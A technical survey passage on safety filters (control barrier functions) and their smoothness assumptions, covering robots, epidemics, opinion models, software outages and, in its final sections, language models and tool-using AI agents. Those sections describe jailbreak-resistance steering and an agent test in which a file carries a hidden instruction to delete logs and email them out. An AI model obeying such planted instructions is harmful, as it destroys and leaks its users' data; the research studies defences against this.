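Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, reply that Lipschitz constants and noise limits are usually unknown too, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is itself delicate. They keep the Gaussian-process bound and estimate B during the trials. A neural network, trained on artificial functions with known norms, predicts the true norm from the norm of the current fit and the density of the data. The program then generates many random functions that pass close to the same readings. It compares the network's prediction with their average norm plus a statistical margin, and aims for an estimate at least as large as that sum.

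In an example with a true norm of 1, the estimate had to be at least 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. So the method starts cautiously and becomes less strict as data arrive, which is not possible with a fixed B.

The theorem assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of the random functions. That average depends on how many terms the engineer allows in each random function and how large the engineer lets their coefficients be. With the paper's usual choice, the random functions have norms of up to about 10, so they would not reveal a spike with a norm of 500 that the readings had missed. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that some functions violate the assumption, especially those with a very large norm and few readings.

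The PACSBO paper tests the method with a true norm of 2, giving SafeOpt a B of 0.4 and limiting PACSBO's random functions to similarly small norms. SafeOpt made an unsafe trial, while PACSBO did not. This is encouraging, but the paper shows the result for only one function. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee means little with such a tight limit on the coefficients, so the neural network is probably the main reason for PACSBO's result. PACSBO also tuned two settings of a controller for a real pendulum on a rotating arm, with no failures in the 15 samples shown.

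The 2024 paper left a proof of safety to later work. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) supplies one, assuming that the true norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. The true norm is then unlikely to be larger than nearly all the others, much as in conformal prediction. By the paper's formula, 93 random functions are enough to overestimate the norm with 95% probability at 95% confidence. A computer can generate that many in moments, but it draws them from a distribution that the engineer designed. The true function comes from a machine, and nothing ensures that its norm follows the same distribution as theirs. If it doesn't, generating more random functions doesn't help.

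*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) uses theory that doesn't treat the true function as random. The method computes the function with the smallest norm that passes through a set of exact readings. This norm can't exceed the true function's norm, and it rises towards that value as the grid of readings becomes finer. If the true function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the remaining gap shrinks at a predictable rate. One of the paper's algorithms fits a curve to the rising values and reads off the limit, while another uses the rate to estimate an upper bound.

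The results are very accurate for simple functions. For sin(2πx) and one of the kernels, the true norm is 21.192, and the algorithms gave 21.190 and 21.288. The paper states that the second algorithm always gave an upper bound where the true norm was known, but its table shows that for the same function and a rougher kernel, this algorithm gave 4.49873, just below the true 4.49880. The difference is negligible in practice, but it confirms that the algorithm gives an estimate, not a proven bound. Wenzel and colleagues describe the algorithms as partly heuristic when the number of readings is finite.

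Their method requires noise-free readings on a dense grid, and every reading must be safe to take. They used up to 513 points for functions of one variable and 6,561 for functions of two. These conditions can hold when the function is a computer program. In their control example, they want a fast approximation of a slow program that calculates inputs for a chemical reactor. Running the program on a computer is safe and gives the same answer every time. With the estimated norm and an approximation built from 50 points, the error bound held at all 10,000 points of a grid.

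The boat's captain can't meet these conditions, because the readings are noisy and the most important ones lie at the edge of the shoal. The captain would also miss a smooth spike narrower than the grid spacing. Estimating the norm replaces a guess about B with a guess about how typical the true function is, or how fine a grid must be to capture all the function's features. This guess may be easier to make well, and the data can then correct a B that is clearly too small. But the guess is still prior knowledge that the data can't supply.

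### When engineers can know a Lipschitz constant

The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that a locally Lipschitz function must have a Lipschitz constant on a closed and bounded region. The current with the 2 cm spike meets this mild condition, which ensures only that some finite L is correct.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest using physical knowledge or detailed simulations to choose a value for the constant, and leave it to engineers to judge each case. Air resistance on a car is a good example. The force is c·v², so its slope at speed v is 2cv. For a 1,600 kg car with a top speed of 40 m/s, an engineer who is sure that c is at most 1 kg/m can calculate that the deceleration changes by at most 2 × 1 × 40/1,600 = 0.05 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed. This needs no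 test drive, and other engineers can check the limit on c because it has a physical meaning.

*Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) uses a similar calculation to get the Lipschitz constant it needs to check a learned safety proof. For a linear system, it calculates the constant from the size of the region and a known limit on the entries of the system's matrix. In both examples, the engineer already knows the form of the equations, as in adaptive barrier functions. A simulation helps less when the form of the residual is unknown, because the residual is the part of the dynamics that the model lacks.

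When a function maps controller settings to a score, its constant L can be hard to find even if the system's physics is simple. If the boat's filter ignores a current of −0.5 m/s, the boat ends up 0.5/γ metres inside the shoal. The slope of this distance with respect to γ has magnitude 0.5/γ², which is 0.5 at γ = 1 and 50 at γ = 0.1. An L that is valid for one range of settings can therefore be a hundred times too small for another, and the captain would have to know the current to calculate L.

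A Lipschitz constant L is easier to know than a kernel norm mainly where physics limits a rate of change, as with drag at bounded speed. When a robot's foot strikes the ground or a brick begins to slide, the force can change almost instantly, so any valid L is enormous, if one exists at all.

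## Whether social systems meet the assumptions

An engineer can bound the slope of air resistance because the formula is known from physics. Social systems have no such formula, but some have physical limits. For example, a pedestrian can decide instantly to turn round, but her body takes time to follow. Traffic and crowds are therefore the most promising social systems for barrier functions. Opinions have no such inertia, and epidemics are somewhere in between.

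### People as moving bodies

Suppose a pedestrian can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² in any direction, and a robot predicts that she will keep her current velocity. After a tenth of a second, her position can differ from the prediction by at most ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 0.015 m. The difference can reach 1.5 m after one second and 6 m after two. These limits hold however suddenly she changes her mind, so physics provides the bound on change over time that was missing in the boat example when the sluice opened.

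The bound on uncertainty about a person's velocity is small only while the robot can see the person. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) describes a robot that navigates with an ordinary colour camera. When the researchers left out the margin for this uncertainty, someone who changed pace or direction outside the camera's view could close the distance to the robot before the safety filter reacted.

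Learning can give a smaller bound than the physical worst case. *Safe Multi-Agent Interaction through Robust Control Barrier Functions with Learned Uncertainties* (Cheng, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2020) used a Gaussian process to predict how other agents would move. A simulated robot had to cross a space containing 3 to 12 other agents, about half of which ignored everyone around them. In 1,000 trials, the robot collided 15.0% of the time when it used an ordinary barrier filter and 1.5% of the time when the filter had learned bounds. It kept hardly any more distance from the other agents with the learned bounds than with the ordinary filter.

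The other agents were programs with fixed rules, and Cheng and colleagues tuned the kernel on simulations of similar agents. They call their Gaussian assumption strong. A person who meets a robot in a corridor may pass on the left or on the right, but a single Gaussian covering both possibilities peaks in the middle, where the person is least likely to go. Their proof also requires that the robot can accelerate in every direction relative to the other agents, which a car at rest cannot do.

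*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) drops the Gaussian assumption. Its method, conformal risk control, limits the average amount by which an error exceeds its bound instead of how often it does. The simulated pedestrians follow a model trained on recordings of real crowds. The table gives averages over five scenarios with 100 runs each. A violation means the robot broke the safety constraint, whether or not it hit anyone.

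| Filter | Collisions | Violations | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin for uncertainty | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Margin adjusted to the situation | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |

The adjusted margin prevents most collisions while still letting the robot make progress. The violation rate is 53.2%, but the method's 99% safety target applies to each time step separately. In a run of 80 steps, the length used in a simpler test, an independent 1% risk at each step would produce a violation in 55% of runs.

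Their theorem assumes Lipschitz dynamics, bounded inputs for people as well as robots, and a bounded prediction error. It also contains a term for changes in behaviour, and they expect this term to be small if the changes are gradual. A harder problem is that the crowd recordings contain no robots, so the model cannot show how people respond to a robot that gives way whenever they approach.

A few trials have involved real people. In *VertexCBF* (2026), one or two pedestrians deliberately walked into the path of a mobile robot in ten trials, and it avoided them every time. A neural network had learned the barrier function beforehand from an idealised model of the robot. In the one run the paper details, the barrier value fell slightly below zero, and the researchers suggest tyre slip and late perception as causes. As with the quadrotors, ten runs without a collision are compatible with a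 failure rate as high as 26%.

In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) steer a four-legged robot through crowds with conformal bounds but no barrier function. They describe human motion as nonstationary, meaning that its statistical pattern changes, and they guarantee only a limit on the long-run share of steps at which the robot comes too close. This limit is the target rate plus the share of steps at which the robot misses a pedestrian or finds no action it can certify, plus a term that shrinks slowly. With its constant set to 1, that term is still 17 percentage points after 10,000 steps and 11 after a million.

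### Epidemics and large populations

Averages over many people can be smooth even when each person's behaviour is not. Suppose each of a million people independently has a 1% chance of changing some habit on a given day. Each change is a jump, but the daily total will nearly always be within 300 of 10,000. An engineer could safely treat the share of people who have changed as a smooth quantity. This depends on people changing independently, because a million people who hear the same announcement can all change at once.

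Epidemic models rely on this kind of averaging. Samadi, Butler and Paré (2026), in *Robust Safety-Critical Control of Networked SIR Dynamics*, use barrier functions to keep infections within hospital capacity in a network of towns. SIR stands for susceptible, infected and recovered. If xᵢ is the infected share of town i and sᵢ the share who can still catch the disease, then

ẋᵢ = sᵢ·(bᵢ₁x₁ + bᵢ₂x₂ + …) − (a + uᵢ)·xᵢ.

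The b's are infection rates within and between towns, and a is the recovery rate. The input uᵢ is the extra rate at which treatment, testing or quarantine stops infected people from infecting others. The barrier function is the town's limit minus xᵢ.

The controller treats the rates a and b as known constants and learns nothing while it runs. An added error in ẋᵢ represents everything the model leaves out, and the designers assume this error never exceeds 0.15. In the first of their three simulated towns, when every town is at its limit, this bound would cover infection rates up to about 45% higher than expected. A much more contagious variant could exceed that.

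In the simulation, infections in the three towns peaked at 42.6%, 32.9% and 39.6% of the population, below the limits of 45%, 35% and 40%. The theorem does not guarantee this result, because its sufficient condition requires maximum efforts of about 0.75, 1.20 and 0.95, and the simulation allowed only 0.55, 0.77 and 0.41. Two of the towns reached their maximum.

The simulated disturbance also exceeds the assumed bound of 0.15 almost 90% of the time, because it is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. It probably did little harm because it averages out. If the program draws new noise at each of the 10,000 steps in a unit of time, the noise shifts infections by only about one percentage point over that unit. An error in the infection rate would not average out, because it would shift infections in the same direction at every step.

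Samadi and colleagues also try a margin that grows when infections are rare, since small outbreaks are hard to count. This margin lowered the peaks by at most about one percentage point and required 47% more total effort. *Collaborative Safety-Critical Control for Dynamically Coupled Networked Systems* (Butler and Paré, 2023) presents an earlier design in which neighbouring nodes jointly compute a safe set of actions. Its example is also a simulated epidemic.

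*Stability Analysis and Intervention Strategies on a Coupled SIS Epidemic Model* (Xu, Masada and Ishii, 2025) lets the rates depend on public opinion. The infection rate falls linearly from its highest to its lowest value as people take the disease more seriously. The rates therefore stay within fixed limits however much opinion changes, and the Lipschitz constant is the difference between those limits. Linearity is an assumption, however, and real precautions may change abruptly when a government declares an emergency.

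The idea of a barrier function for epidemics dates from 2020, when Ames, Molnár and colleagues published *Safety-Critical Control of Active Interventions for COVID-19 Mitigation*. They fitted epidemic models to American data on cases and mobility, then calculated how much distancing would keep infections, hospital admissions and deaths below chosen limits. They applied these interventions only in the model.

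### What a week's delay costs

Suppose a region can cope with 1,000 infections at a time, and infections grow at a continuous rate of 10% a day, so they double every ln 2/0.1 = 6.9 days. If reports arrive a week late, the true number is about twice the reported number. A filter that treats the reported number as current will use a figure of about 500 when the region has already reached its limit.

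A second 2020 paper by the same group, *Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models With Measurement Delays*, proposes using the model to predict the present from the old data. This works if the model's growth rate is right. If the rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15% a day, a report of 500 may mean anywhere from 710 to 1,430 current infections, and the filter has to act as though the region had reached its limit once reports reach 350. If restrictions take days to work, it has to act even earlier. Samadi and colleagues leave reporting delays to future work.

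The infection curve in this example is smooth, and its growth rate has a known upper limit. But growth multiplies every error during the delay. A filter that allows for 15% growth leaves about half the capacity unused if the true rate is 5%.

### Thresholds and tipping points

Averaging helps less when people copy one another. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 follows, and eventually all 100 riot. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the average threshold rises by only 0.01, but nobody follows the first rioter and the riot ends with one person.

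Knowing the crowd's average attitude precisely is therefore not enough to forecast the outcome. A barrier function requires less information because it uses only a prediction of the next step. In the first crowd one more person joins at each step, and in the second nobody joins after the first rioter, so an error bound of one person per step covers the difference. If the police see the count at every step and can remove people as fast as they join, the same filter can contain both crowds.

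The filter has more difficulty when many people have similar thresholds. If the other 99 people all had a threshold of 1, they would all join at the second step. Let F(r) be the number of people who riot after seeing r rioters. In Granovetter's first crowd, F rises by one for each additional rioter, so L = 1. With 99 identical thresholds, F jumps from 1 to 100.

Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the final size of the riot grows gradually to 6 people, and just beyond that value it jumps to nearly 100. F is smooth everywhere, and its greatest slope is about 3.3. But a controller with data only from crowds of up to 6 would have observed slopes no greater than about 1, so if it estimated L from those data, its estimate would be less than a third of the true value.

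Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, found a tipping point in an experiment with 194 people recruited online. They divided the participants into ten groups, whose members earned money by agreeing in pairs on a name for a face. After each group had settled on a name, confederates making up between 15% and 35% of the group began to insist on another. They changed the convention when they reached about 25% of the group and failed when they were fewer, and in one case a single person made the difference.

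This is good evidence that human groups can tip, but an engineer can't assume the same critical size elsewhere. The groups had only 20 to 30 members, so one person was 3% to 5% of the total. Centola and colleagues expect the critical size to vary from one social setting to another.

Control researchers have since used committed minorities as a control input. In *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast*, Raineri, Ye and Zino (2026) give each simulated person an action of +1 or −1, depending on the sign of a weighted sum of other people's actions and opinions. The action flips when the sum crosses zero, and because of this jump the dynamics have no Lipschitz constant. They acknowledge that nobody can control people as one controls an engineered system, and describe what they study as influence.

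### Opinion models in which the modeller chooses L

The Hegselmann–Krause model, a standard account of how opinions spread, has people ignore any opinion further from their own than a fixed distance. A tiny change of opinion across this cut-off switches the influence off completely. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, note that other researchers have questioned the psychology behind such a hard cut-off. In their own model, a recommendation u pulls a person with opinion x towards

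u·exp(−α(u − x)²),

where opinions run from −1 to 1, and α sets how quickly people discount views unlike their own. The Lipschitz constant of this expression is √(2α)·u·exp(−½).

*Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler linear model, in which each person's next opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, other people's opinions and the recommendation. The table compares the models, with u = 1 for the smooth curves.

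| Model | How influence depends on distance | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The pull grows in proportion to distance | At most 1 |
| Smooth, α = 4 | Acceptance halves at a distance of 0.42 | 1.7 |
| Smooth, α = 100 | Acceptance halves at a distance of 0.08 | 8.6 |
| Hard cut-off | Influence stops at the cut-off | None |

The modeller sets L by choosing an equation and a value of α. As with the boat's survey of the current, finitely many measurements cannot rule out a jump between them. Sprenger and colleagues also design a recommender that plans ahead with their model, but they treat it only as a benchmark, because it needs perfect knowledge of people's opinions and how they change.

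Even in the smooth model, a small change in input can produce a large change in outcome. Suppose α = 4, everyone starts at 0, and a platform recommends the same position to all of them. By the model's equations, a recommendation of 0.7 eventually brings everyone to 0.7, but a recommendation of 0.9 leaves them at about 0.05 because they find it too extreme to accept. The switch between these outcomes occurs at a recommendation of 0.78. Barrier filters usually assume that the effect of an input is proportional to its size, so that pushing harder always helps. A filter that relied on a harder push near the edge of a safe set would fail in this model, even though L is finite and known.

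Feasibility can also fail. In *Steering opinion dynamics through control of social networks* (2024), the controller changes how strongly people influence one another. For some starting opinions, it cannot bring the population to the target, no matter how fast it acts.

### People who respond to the rule

Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*, argued that economists could not use relationships from past data to predict the effects of a new policy. People's decisions depend on what they expect the government to do, so a change of policy changes the relationships. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation cuts unemployment by half a point. In data from a period when people expected 2% inflation, unemployment is one point lower in years with 4% inflation than in years with 2%. If the central bank now aims for 4% every year, people come to expect it, and the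 reduction in unemployment disappears.

An adaptive barrier function assumes that the unknown parameter θ is constant, but when θ describes people's behaviour, it may change in response to the safety filter. For example, pedestrians who learn that robots always stop may start to step out in front of them. An estimate of θ based on data recorded before the robots arrived would not reflect this change.

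Lucas did not say how large such changes would be. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, supply a condition that limits them. Let D(p) be the distribution of the data when a rule with parameters p is in force. They call the response ε-sensitive if, for any two settings p and p′,

W(D(p), D(p′)) ≤ ε·‖p − p′‖,

where W is the average distance by which one would have to move the data to turn one distribution into the other. This is a Lipschitz condition with constant ε, in which the rule takes the place of the state.

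For example, suppose a lender accepts everyone whose credit score reaches a cut-off. Applicants can raise their scores by up to 20 points, but do so only if it gets them the loan. If everyone starts at 600 and the cut-off is 620, they all move to 620. If the cut-off is 620.1, they all stay at 600. Raising the cut-off by 0.1 therefore changes everyone's score by 20 points, a ratio of 200. A smaller change would give a larger ratio, so no finite ε bounds it.

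Now suppose the original scores are spread evenly between 500 and 700. Only a tenth of applicants are within reach of the cut-off, and a small change in the cut-off moves the data by about 0.2 times as much, so ε is about 0.2. As with Granovetter's thresholds, variety among people makes the total response smooth. But if someone publishes an easy way to gain 50 points, the response to the cut-off changes suddenly, and the old ε no longer applies.

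Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε is small enough for the loss function, repeated retraining converges to a rule that remains the best for the data it produces. If each round halves the distance to that rule, about 3% of the distance remains after five rounds. The theorem describes where retraining ends up, and the lender may make bad decisions before then.

### A break in a weekly series

A large total can change faster than any of these methods could relearn it. The US Department of Labor reported on 26 March 2020 that new claims for unemployment insurance nationwide had risen from 282,000 in the week ending 14 March to 3.28 million in the following week. The previous record was 695,000, in October 1982. The pandemic and the closures affected millions of people at once, so their decisions were far from independent.

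An engineer could have covered this rise in advance only by assuming that claims might change by 3 million in a week, more than ten times their level at the time. One reading would have been enough to detect the break, but relearning would have taken much longer. The boat's filter needed four readings to settle on the right one of its three candidate models, which would be four weeks here. Weighted conformal prediction with ρ = 0.95 needs 58 readings before the old data have less than 5% of the weight, which would have taken until late April 2021.

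For any safety limit between 282,000 and 3.28 million, the first reading that showed the change was also the first one over the limit. Daily counts would have given some warning, and officials who knew about the closures could have expected a rise. A controller that learned only from the weekly series would have had neither kind of information.

No published study appears to have tested a learned barrier function on a real epidemic, market or online network. The COVID-19 studies calculated interventions but did not carry them out, and the robot trials involved only a few pedestrians at a time. An epidemic also cannot be repeated for the 299 trials needed to show a failure rate below 1%.

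## Whether software systems and AI agents meet the assumptions

Barrier functions that learn their dynamics have less to rely on in software than in traffic or crowds. A pedestrian's body limits how far she can move in a tenth of a second, but no similar limit applies to a program, which may give a completely different answer when one digit of its input changes. Someone may also replace the program between one request and the next. Some parts of programs are smooth, however, and recent work on AI agents replaces smoothness with other assumptions.

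### Parnas on why software is unreliable

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) explains why he resigned from a US government panel on missile-defence software. His first essay sorts engineering products by the mathematics that describes them. Continuous functions describe an analogue system, such as an amplifier, so a small change in its input causes only a small change in its output. An engineer who keeps the parts within their normal range can rule out surprises by calculation. A set of traffic lights is not continuous, but it has so few states that an engineer can test them all. Computer hardware has far too many states for that, but manufacturers build it from many copies of small circuits, which they can test exhaustively.

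Software has an enormous number of states and little repetition, and Parnas says the functions describing it are not continuous, so a program that works with inputs of 59 and 61 may still fail with 60. He considers this a fundamental difference that better technology will not remove. He saw some promise in dividing programs into small modules and in replacing calculus with logic, but thought progress was very slow.

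Missile defence also faced abrupt changes over time. Its designers had to make assumptions about the enemy's weapons, which the enemy could change on the day of battle.

### Programs with a Lipschitz constant

Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012), in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, argue that many everyday programs are continuous. Most discontinuities come from branches, where a program does one thing if a condition holds and another if it doesn't. But a branch causes no discontinuity if both alternatives give the same result at the point where the condition changes. For example, the boat's filter switches from the captain's command to its own minimum only where the two are equal, so the command never jumps.

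Their method checks each branch in this way and uses induction for loops. To get a Lipschitz constant, it also bounds the slope along each path through the program. The table gives some of their examples. The knapsack program picks the most valuable set of items that fits within a budget.

| Program | What changes | Output | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | The numbers in the list | The sorted list | 1 |
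| Shortest path | The lengths of N roads | The distance | N |
| Shortest path | The lengths of N roads | The route | None |
| Knapsack | The values of N items | The total value | N |
| Knapsack | The costs or the budget | The total value | None |

Suppose two routes take 10 and 10.1 minutes. If the first becomes 0.2 minutes slower, the shortest time rises by only 0.1 minutes, but the route changes completely. If the only item for sale costs £10 and is worth £100, cutting the budget from £10 to £9.99 reduces the total value from £100 to zero.

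An engineer can prove a Lipschitz constant from source code, but not from a finite set of readings. This doesn't help with a residual whose code the engineer doesn't have. Chaudhuri and colleagues also concede that complete software systems are rarely continuous, and their analysis can only find the modules that are.

Continuity alone does not give an error bound either. A program that computes eˣ is continuous but greatly amplifies errors when x is large. Any program whose input is a whole number is trivially continuous, because two different whole numbers are always at least 1 apart. For a count, the filter therefore needs a Lipschitz constant.

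### Queues and load

Engineers who use feedback to control computing systems often work with totals, such as load or queue length, and treat them as continuous, so the boat's equation applies almost unchanged. If x is the number of free places in a queue, u the number of requests the servers complete each second, and d the negative of the number that arrive each second, then ẋ = u + d. The queue doesn't overflow as long as x stays at or above zero.

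If 1,000 requests arrive each second and 200 places are free, the filter requires the servers to complete at least 800 requests a second. Each request changes x by only 1, so treating x as continuous introduces little error. If the requests come from many people acting independently, the number in any second will nearly always be within 100 of 1,000.

The difficulty is again a sudden change over time. If arrivals jump to 1,500 a second while the filter still assumes 1,000, the formula for the boat's deadline gives ln(1 + 200/500), or about 0.34 seconds, before the queue overflows. People whose requests fail also tend to try again, so requests are no longer independent. An engineer can set a physical limit on arrivals, such as the capacity of the incoming connection, but being ready for that many arrivals at all times may require many idle servers.

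### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025, a routine database change caused what the company called its worst outage since 2019. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes how it happened.

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model reads a file that lists its input features, and a database query rebuilt this file every five minutes. At 11:05 engineers changed some permissions so that database users could see the details of a second set of tables. The query didn't specify which set it wanted, so it began to return duplicates. The model had been using about 60 features, and the software had reserved memory for at most 200. The new file had more than 200, and the software failed. (Prince also says that the file doubled in size, which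 would give only about 120 features, so the exact growth is unclear.)

Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software. The newer one returned error pages. The older one kept working but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away many real visitors.

The outage combined both kinds of jump, and either alone might have done little harm. The limit was a jump in state, because on any day the software would have worked with 200 features and failed with 201. The permissions change was a jump in time, because it replaced the process that produced the file.

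During the rollout, the database produced a good file or a bad one depending on which machines ran the query. The network recovered and failed again every few minutes, which led the engineers to suspect an attack. The system was in effect switching at random between two regimes, as in Guo's example of a controller that cannot observe which regime applies.

Suppose a barrier filter had protected the system, with h equal to 200 minus the number of features. Prince describes the file as previously fixed in size, so every reading would have given h = 140 and ḣ = 0. A model trained on these readings would have predicted no change, with a small error bound. The number of features then passed the limit in a single update, so no intermediate reading would have shown h falling toward zero.

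A Gaussian process trained on how the software responded to different numbers of features would have done somewhat better. All its data would have been near 60 features, so its standard deviation would have been large near 200, and a filter could have rejected the file for that reason. But someone would first have had to choose the number of features as a state to monitor. An engineer who had thought of that could have compared the number with 200 before sending out the file, which requires no learning. A Lipschitz proof would not have covered the file either, because Chaudhuri and colleagues define the distance between two lists of different lengths as infinite.

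Cloudflare detected the problem within minutes but took about three hours to correct it. By Prince's timeline, the first customer errors appeared at 11:28 and an automated test caught them at 11:31. The engineers stopped sending out new files at 14:24 and had restored most traffic by 14:30. For the boat's deadline, the relevant delay is the time to a working correction.

After the repair, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the company's control panel for about 50 minutes. The engineers solved this by letting the system process more requests at once. A barrier filter would suit this second problem much better, because the backlog is a large total that shrinks roughly in proportion to the capacity added.

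### Barrier functions inside language models

A language model is also a program, but it mostly does smooth arithmetic on long lists of numbers, so some researchers have used barrier functions to keep its output from becoming toxic. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes one such filter, which removes undesirable words while the model is choosing the next one. Other designs change the numbers inside the model.

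Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, treat the layers of a model as moments in time. As the text passes through the layers, the numbers that represent each token (a word or part of one) move along a path. A classifier gives the last token a toxicity score, and h is a chosen threshold minus that score. The controller acts by changing the numbers for the first token. To keep h above a margin m, rather than just above zero, they use a function such as

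V = ln(h/(h − m)),

which goes to infinity as h falls to m.

The controller does not learn the dynamics, because the engineer already has the model's weights. It does need a toxicity score with a continuous second derivative. The filter has to differentiate the score twice because the controller affects the last token only indirectly, as a boat's engine affects its position by changing its acceleration. Many classifiers don't meet this condition because they use units whose slope changes abruptly. Singh and colleagues suggest running the filter on a smooth copy of the classifier. If the copy keeps a margin of at least m and the two scores never differ by more than r, the original keeps a margin of at least m − r. But an engineer who trains such a copy has to bound the difference over every possible state, which can't be done by testing a finite number of points.

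The paper states that its guarantees apply to a mathematical idealisation and not to a deployed language model. Its equations omit a real model's separate layers, limited numerical precision and random choice of words. The theorem also places no limit on how far the controller can change the first token, and the experiments use a small simulated transformer.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, learn the barrier function instead of the dynamics. They collect the model's internal states while it processes safe and unsafe answers, and train a neural network b to be positive for the safe ones and negative for the unsafe ones. Let z be the internal state. When b predicts that the next state will be unsafe, the filter takes the planned change in z and finds the nearest change u that satisfies

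∇b(z)·u ≥ −αb(z), with α a positive constant.

This is the ordinary barrier condition for a system with ż = u. They therefore assume that the controller can move the internal state freely, which leaves no residual to estimate. They also assume that b is continuously differentiable and that the internal state evolves in a locally Lipschitz way over each step.

Tran and colleagues report large reductions in successful attacks across four families of models and ten kinds of attack. Their guarantee assumes that b correctly describes what is unsafe. This may not hold, because the training labels apply to whole answers. If an answer becomes harmful only in its last sentence, the network also learns to treat the harmless opening as unsafe.

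The Lipschitz assumption is also more doubtful here than for the boat. Running the boat's filter more often reduces how far the boat moves between readings. A language model adds one token at a time, and the engineer cannot observe it halfway between two tokens. If choosing "now" instead of "not" moves the internal state a long way, the engineer cannot reduce that movement by using a shorter time step.

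### A certificate that does without smoothness

AI agents add a further difficulty because they act on other software. An agent here is a language model that calls tools, for example to read a file, delete it or send an email, and some of these actions cannot be undone. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) presents a filter that limits the probability of irreversible harm without any assumption about smoothness.

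They replace the agent's whole history with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it may write files and whether someone has confirmed the task. Four facts give 16 states. This turns the problem into the kind that Parnas considered manageable, a discrete system small enough to check completely. Their guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the tool call. They don't change with time, and the rest of the history makes no difference.
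- The engineer can list every possible outcome of each call in each state.
- Harm is permanent, and the agent can always halt safely.
- The environment responds in the same way whichever model makes the call.

A jump in state causes no problem under these assumptions, because the method never uses data from one state to make predictions about another. It therefore needs separate data for every combination of state and call. Each additional fact doubles the number of states, so 20 facts would give more than a million.

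**The confidence sets.** The engineer estimates the probability of each outcome from logs of past runs. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method considers every set of probabilities q whose total difference from the estimate p̂ is at most

r = √((2/n)·ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)).

Here n is the number of logged uses of the call in that state, k is the number of outcomes the engineer listed, R is the number of state–call combinations with more than one outcome, and δ is the accepted probability that at least one of these sets excludes the true probabilities. The engineer has to fix n before looking at the logs, because the number of times an agent uses a call may depend on what happened earlier. If the logs contain fewer than n uses, the method allows every probability distribution over the listed outcomes.

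**The worst-case recursion.** Let V₀ be 1 in harmful states and 0 elsewhere. The highest risk with k steps left is then

Vₖ(s) = the maximum of q₁Vₖ₋₁(s₁) + q₂Vₖ₋₁(s₂) + …,

where s₁, s₂, … are the possible next states. The maximum covers every call that the filter permits in state s and every q in the confidence set for that call. In harmful states Vₖ stays at 1, and after a halt it is 0. The result is an upper limit for any agent, including one that is trying to cause harm. If the limit for the whole task exceeds the permitted risk, the method forbids one call after another until it doesn't. It always succeeds, because an agent that can only halt is safe.

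For example, suppose the logs contain 4,000 uses of a call with two possible outcomes, and 2% of them led to harm. With R = 100 and δ = 0.05, r is 0.064. Raising one probability means lowering the other by the same amount, so the worst case adds half of r to the probability of harm, bringing it to 5.2%. This is slightly over a 5% budget, so the filter would forbid the call. If a call never appears in the logs and the engineer listed harm as a possible outcome, its worst-case risk would be 100%.

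### The tests

Baheri and Wei compared the certified risk limit with the true risk on a simulated grid with known probabilities. They generated 100 sets of logs, each with 12,000 runs, and built a filter from each set. The true worst-case risk was always below both the certified limit and the 10% budget. The certified limit averaged 7.4% and the true risk averaged 0.8%, so the filters were quite cautious.

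The second test used a simulated file system in which the agent had to get confirmation before changing a file. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A filter that treated the estimated probabilities as exact detected no risk and permitted everything, and a hostile agent caused harm every time. The new filter blocked 4.2% of the combinations of state and call, which was enough to stop the hostile agent.

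They then used the same filter with the scripted agent and with language models of three sizes, each at two randomness settings, for a total of seven controllers. Each controller completed 150 runs. In 39 of the 7-billion-parameter model's runs, the first file it read contained a hidden instruction to delete some logs and email them out. The table shows the scripted agent and each language model at its less random setting.

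| Controller | Unsafe without filter | Unsafe with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

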